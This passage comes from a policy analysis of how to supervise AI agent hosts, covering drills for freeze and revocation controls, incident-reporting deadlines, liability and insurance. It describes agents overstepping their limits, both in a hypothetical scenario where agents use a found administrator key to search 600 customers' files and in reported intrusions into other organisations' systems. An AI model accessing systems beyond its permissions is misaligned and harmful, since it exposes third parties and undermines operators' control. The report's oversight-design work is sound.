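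An American order could often be narrower. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend individual accounts and patterns of use, so the secretary could stop a faulty payment function without interrupting hospital scheduling in Ohio or Germany. A narrower order may not be possible when the fault is in the model itself. For such cases, governments could agree to warn each other before an order takes effect, or immediately afterwards if the order can't wait, and to exchange lists of the essential services that depend on each provider.

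## Testing, incident reports and liability

A supervisor that wants freeze controls to work has to test them itself or make hosts do so. The AI Kill Switch Act would require CISA to check a shutdown only after ordering one. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to companies that test and repair their controls, but the 30 days never begin for a company that doesn't test and so never discovers the defect.

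### Testing the four controls

The table suggests a test for each control. The pass marks are illustrative, and a supervisor would adjust them to the agents' work.

| Control | Test | Possible pass mark | How an unsafe host could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Draw 3,000 payments at random from banks' records and look for each in the host's log | All 3,000 appear, with the right agent, amount and recipient | Its log omits only actions that no bank records |
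| Revocation | Revoke 1,000 test agents' tokens without warning, while each agent keeps trying to pay the supervisor one cent | Banks refuse every payment after 60 seconds | Copied keys and unrecorded sub-agents still work |
| Freeze | Order a freeze of 2,000 agents that share a trait, at a time the host doesn't know in advance | No new outside action after one minute; at most 1% of the frozen agents lack the trait | A real fault also disables the software that carries out the freeze |
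| Restoration | Plant a false account number in test agents' memory, wait a week, then order a restoration | All agents run again within an hour, without the false number and without repeating a payment | The supervisor says which number is false, whereas in a real attack someone has to notice it |

The size of the log sample determines what it can prove. If a share q of payments is missing from the log, the chance that n random payments all appear in it is

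(1 − q)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. If all 3,000 payments appear, the supervisor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is missing. If the same rate held for all the hypothetical host's actions, up to 288,000 a day could still be missing. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the supervisor would need about 30,000 payments, which is manageable if banks supply their records in a standard format.

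Random samples are also likely to miss a fault that affects only a few agents. If 20 of the 200,000 agents are faulty and all agents pay equally often, a sample of 3,000 payments has only a 26% chance of including any of theirs. The supervisor should also check payments that look risky, such as large ones to new recipients.

In a revocation test, the slowest result matters more than the average. If 999 tokens stop working after two seconds and one keeps working for an hour, the average is still only 5.6 seconds. The test should also include a sub-agent and a payment scheduled for the next day, because both can continue after the original token stops working.

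Freeze drills can harm real customers, so a host could start with test copies of agents before freezing invoice agents at a quiet hour. For hospital scheduling, the drill should also check whether staff can run a full shift by hand. Some drills should be unannounced and held at night, because a host that knows the date can put its best engineers on duty.

### How finance tests its defences

Financial supervisors already run demanding tests of this kind. The Bank of England began CBEST, its programme of simulated attacks on financial firms, in 2014. Under DORA, most EU financial companies must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Important institutions that authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years.

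In such a test, specialists first study who might attack the bank and how. A "red team" then tries those methods on the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while only a few people at the bank know about the test. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank must plan repairs. Banks that depend on the same technology supplier can share a test of it, and this arrangement would suit a large agent host.

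The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST tests describe recurring basic weaknesses, including badly protected passwords, excessive access rights and slow detection. Regulators have supervised the tested firms closely for decades, so a young agent host is unlikely to do better. The tests produce a repair plan instead of a pass or fail. Supervisors of agent hosts could copy this, since a fixed pass mark encourages hosts to prepare for the test and neglect everything else.

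The cost of a test depends mostly on skilled labour. Five testers working for twelve weeks at an assumed €1,500 a day each would cost €450,000, or €150,000 a year if the test is done every three years. That yearly cost is about 0.2% of the hypothetical host's revenue, but 7.5% of revenue for the developer service with 12 employees. A shared test or a public subsidy would make more sense for the smaller firm than an exemption, because its agents can alter software at 300 hospitals.

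### Who must report an incident, and when

Tests find only the weaknesses someone thought to look for, so supervisors also need reports of real failures. The main American scheme, under the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is not yet in force. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent the rule to the White House a year later. It was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

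The proposed version would cover companies in the sixteen sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses, along with some smaller ones. CISA has not yet settled whether it would also apply to foreign companies, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would cover developers of models that the Commerce Department considers a significant risk. They would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, even if it does no damage. They would also have to report near misses, where only luck or a third party prevented serious harm. A host that runs someone else's model without modifying it would not have to report.

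| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
| DORA | In force | A major technology incident at a financial company | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report a month after the update |
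| CIRCIA | Not in force; final rule pending | Substantial loss of data or service, serious safety effects, major disruption or a significant compromise through a third party | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill; referred to a House committee in June | Evasion of oversight, unauthorised access, theft of model weights, certain dangerous capabilities, near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent |
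| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill; in a House committee | A covered incident, such as a system pursuing an unintended goal | 15 days after becoming aware |

Suppose an agent on the hypothetical host, which is based in the EU, can't open an invoice. Without being told to, it finds an administrator's key in a shared folder and uses it to search other customers' files. Other agents do the same. By the time the host notices, at 10:00 on a Monday, the agents have opened the files of 600 customers, including a bank and an American hospital. The host informs the bank, the hospital and the model provider at 11:00, and the bank classifies the incident as major at 15:00.

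| Due | Who reports | To whom | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 19:00 | Bank | Financial supervisor | DORA |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Host | National cybersecurity authority | NIS2, early warning |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Host | National cybersecurity authority | NIS2, fuller notice |
| Thursday, 11:00 | Hospital | CISA | CIRCIA, once in force |
| Thursday, 19:00 | Bank | Financial supervisor | DORA, update |
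| Monday of the second week | Model provider | Commerce Department | AI Incident Reporting Act, if passed |
| Tuesday of the third week | Model provider | Department of Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act, if passed |
| About a month after the incident | Host and bank, separately | Their own authorities | NIS2 and DORA, final reports |

The last two American reports would be due only if the model and its provider met the bills' thresholds. The provider could also argue that its model was still pursuing the intended goal of finding an invoice, but by unintended means.

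The European duty depends partly on intent as well. NIS2's detailed rules treat a compromise of a cloud provider's data as significant if it appears malicious or affects more than 5% of users in the EU. No person meant harm here, but the host must still report because the agents reached about 6% of its customers. If the agents had opened only 400 customers' files, the host might not have had to report unless the incident passed another threshold, such as a €500,000 loss. The host might also have to report its own response, because NIS2 treats a cloud service being completely unavailable for over 30 minutes as a significant incident.

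Shorter reporting deadlines don't help if a company hasn't understood its own alerts. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't identify its own agents until 20 July, over three weeks after the first alert. If the deadlines ran from that date, a report would have been due on 27 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act and on 4 August under the Kill Switch Act. A rule could instead require a preliminary report whenever a company can't explain a serious alert within, say, three days.

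Victims may not know there is anything to report. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in a review that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Neither American bill would require the developer to tell the victims.

State AI laws also exclude many of these cases. In California, New York and Illinois, developers must report incidents that involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not disclose earlier intrusions by its agents, including one at the coding platform RubyGems, until outside researchers found them.

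To encourage candour, the AI Incident Reporting Act would keep a developer's report out of court and bar governments from using it to regulate or penalise that developer. Victims could still sue with independent evidence. But an agency could order a repair based on a report of a failed freeze only if national security or public safety was at risk. If the Act barred the use of reports only for fines and lawsuits, it would still encourage reporting and let supervisors order repairs.

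### Who is liable for a break-in

If the 600 customers wanted compensation, they could make claims against several companies at once.

| Party | Strongest argument against it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | It knew that its model broke into systems and supplied it without adequate safeguards | The host chose the agent's tools and permissions |
| Platform | It left an administrator's key where agents could find it, or its freeze failed | The model behaved in a way that nobody could expect |
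| Customer | It gave its agent excessive permissions or ignored warnings | It only asked for an invoice |
| Connected service | It accepted a credential after learning that someone had revoked it | The credential looked valid |

In this example, the host has the weakest defence because it controlled the folder. If the agent had instead found an unknown flaw in well-secured software, the provider might bear more of the blame.

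American civil suits would most likely rest on negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The victim would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which becomes easier as incidents accumulate. Test results could become evidence. For example, a host that failed a freeze drill in March and did nothing would struggle to argue that a failure in June was unforeseeable. California has barred defendants from escaping civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously, but a victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

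The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A patient hurt by a faulty scheduling agent might therefore have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by companies, so a firm whose agent paid a forged invoice would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

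Criminal liability is much harder to establish. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession.

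Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on current law to bring a charge. Prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Ohm's substitution avoids this problem by assuming a human who knew what he was doing. Intent is also hard to attribute to a company, because its criminal liability depends on what specific employees intended, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains.

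Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company whose agent broke into a system could say it didn't know agents might do that. This is a strong argument for negligence, but knowing that agents sometimes break in is different from intending a particular break-in. However, courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) lists evidence that could matter, such as ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions. Much of this evidence would come from the company's own logs.

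Cohen and colleagues argue that the recklessness clause of the 1986 law could apply to a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. But the clause covers reckless damage only if the unauthorised access was intentional. Their main precedent is a 1991 case about a student whose self-copying program spread further than he expected. He meant the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI apparently had no such aim.

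A federal appeals court made a related distinction in August. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI assistant that shops for users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court lifted an order against the assistant because the user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon, so the user was accessing the site with the assistant as a tool. Under this reasoning, someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop looks like the user in that case. The court left open how to treat agents that run on a host's servers, which contact other companies directly.

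Congress is considering more direct rules. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do and failed to install reasonable safeguards (Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). This standard depends on the company's precautions, which a court can examine, rather than on the agent's intent. A proposal from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

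Many cases will still not lead to lawsuits. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes a much smaller case, in which an agent booked its owner into gym classes weeks further ahead than the rules allowed. Nobody would sue over that, but if a platform's agents did it thousands of times, they could cause real losses without giving any single victim a reason to sue.

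### When a platform freezes the wrong agents

A host that fears these claims may freeze too many agents. If it wrongly stopped all 20 of an average customer's agents for a week, and each idle agent lost the customer €10 an hour, the total loss would be €33,600. The customer pays the host about €8,000 a year, so a refund of one week's fees would be about €154. Technology contracts often limit a supplier's liability to a year's fees and exclude lost profits, which would leave the customer with most of the loss. Many courts won't enforce such limits against deliberate wrongdoing, but that exception wouldn't cover an honest mistake.

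The division of losses also affects when a host will freeze its agents. In the earlier example, an affected invoice agent loses €1,000 an hour and an idle healthy one costs €10, so a freeze is worthwhile when more than about 1% of a group is affected. Now suppose the host pays a share a of the harm from affected agents and a share b of the cost of stopping healthy ones. A host that considers only its own money will freeze the group when the proportion affected exceeds

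10b / (1,000a + 10b)

The threshold stays at 1% when the host pays the same share of the losses from wrongful freezes as of the harm from faulty agents. If a contract makes the host pay for every wrongful freeze but only a tenth of the harm from faulty agents, the threshold rises to about 9%. If the law shields the host from all claims over freezes, the threshold drops to zero and the host will freeze agents on the slightest suspicion.

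A safe harbour, a legal shield for hosts that meet set conditions, should therefore be limited. It could protect a host from large damages claims if the host recorded evidence of a fault, froze the narrowest group of agents it could identify, told customers promptly and reviewed the freeze within a day. The host could still pay a small fixed amount for each healthy agent it stopped. In the earlier freeze of 2,000 suspect agents, paying €10 for each of the 1,980 healthy ones would cost €19,800, a modest sum compared with the 18,000 wrong actions the freeze prevented.

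The shield would also have to last, because a host's lawyers would hesitate to rely on a protection that might disappear within months. A 2015 American law gives companies that share information about cyber threats protection from some lawsuits. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the next month, but only until the end of January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. In November 2026, infrastructure associations were asking Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

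Insurance could cover part of the remaining loss, and insurers could charge less to hosts that do well in drills. But cyber policies often pay for interruptions that follow an attack or a technical failure, and an insurer could argue that a precautionary freeze is neither. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A hospital should check whether its policy covers a freeze by its host or a government before relying on the policy or the agents.

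### Costs, auditors and new targets

Reporting is cheap for an average company. CISA has estimated that CIRCIA will cost $2.6 billion over 11 years and cover more than 300,000 organisations (*Cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure delayed to 2026*), an average of less than $800 a year each. The hypothetical host's largest expense would be the team that can stop agents at any hour, at €2 million, or 2.5% of revenue.

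Conflicting rules could raise these costs. CIRCIA lets a company skip a report if it has already sent a similar one to another federal agency, but Fein and colleagues note that the proposed rule named no existing report that would qualify. Bhagwat Swaroop, who runs the software company Sonatype, told TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026) that differing state laws are manageable if they seek the same outcomes. Compliance becomes expensive when states require incompatible technical measures. Regulators could therefore agree on how quickly a freeze must work and let each host decide how to build it.

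Finding qualified testers may be harder than paying for them. If 200 hosts each needed five testers for twelve weeks every three years, the work would occupy about 100 full-time specialists who understand both agents and live attacks. Banks and AI companies compete for the same people. California is setting up a registry of AI auditors, which would help hosts find them but wouldn't train any. Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them, so a supervisor could choose the auditor instead and bill the host.

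The new controls would attract attackers. Reports to CISA could contain details of companies' systems and unfixed flaws, and participants at the agency's June meetings warned about collecting these in one place. A list of failed revocation tests would be just as useful to an attacker. Supervisors could ask for the full technical details only when they need them and store them separately from the company's name.

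A shutdown control is an even better target, since whoever steals it could stop 200,000 agents and demand a ransom to restart them. Requiring two people to approve a freeze makes theft harder but can also delay the response to a real emergency. If each person is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is reachable only 90% of the time. If any two of three people can approve, enough of them are reachable 99.3% of the time. The approvers should use hardware keys and a network that the agents can't reach, and the red team should try to steal the control as part of its test.
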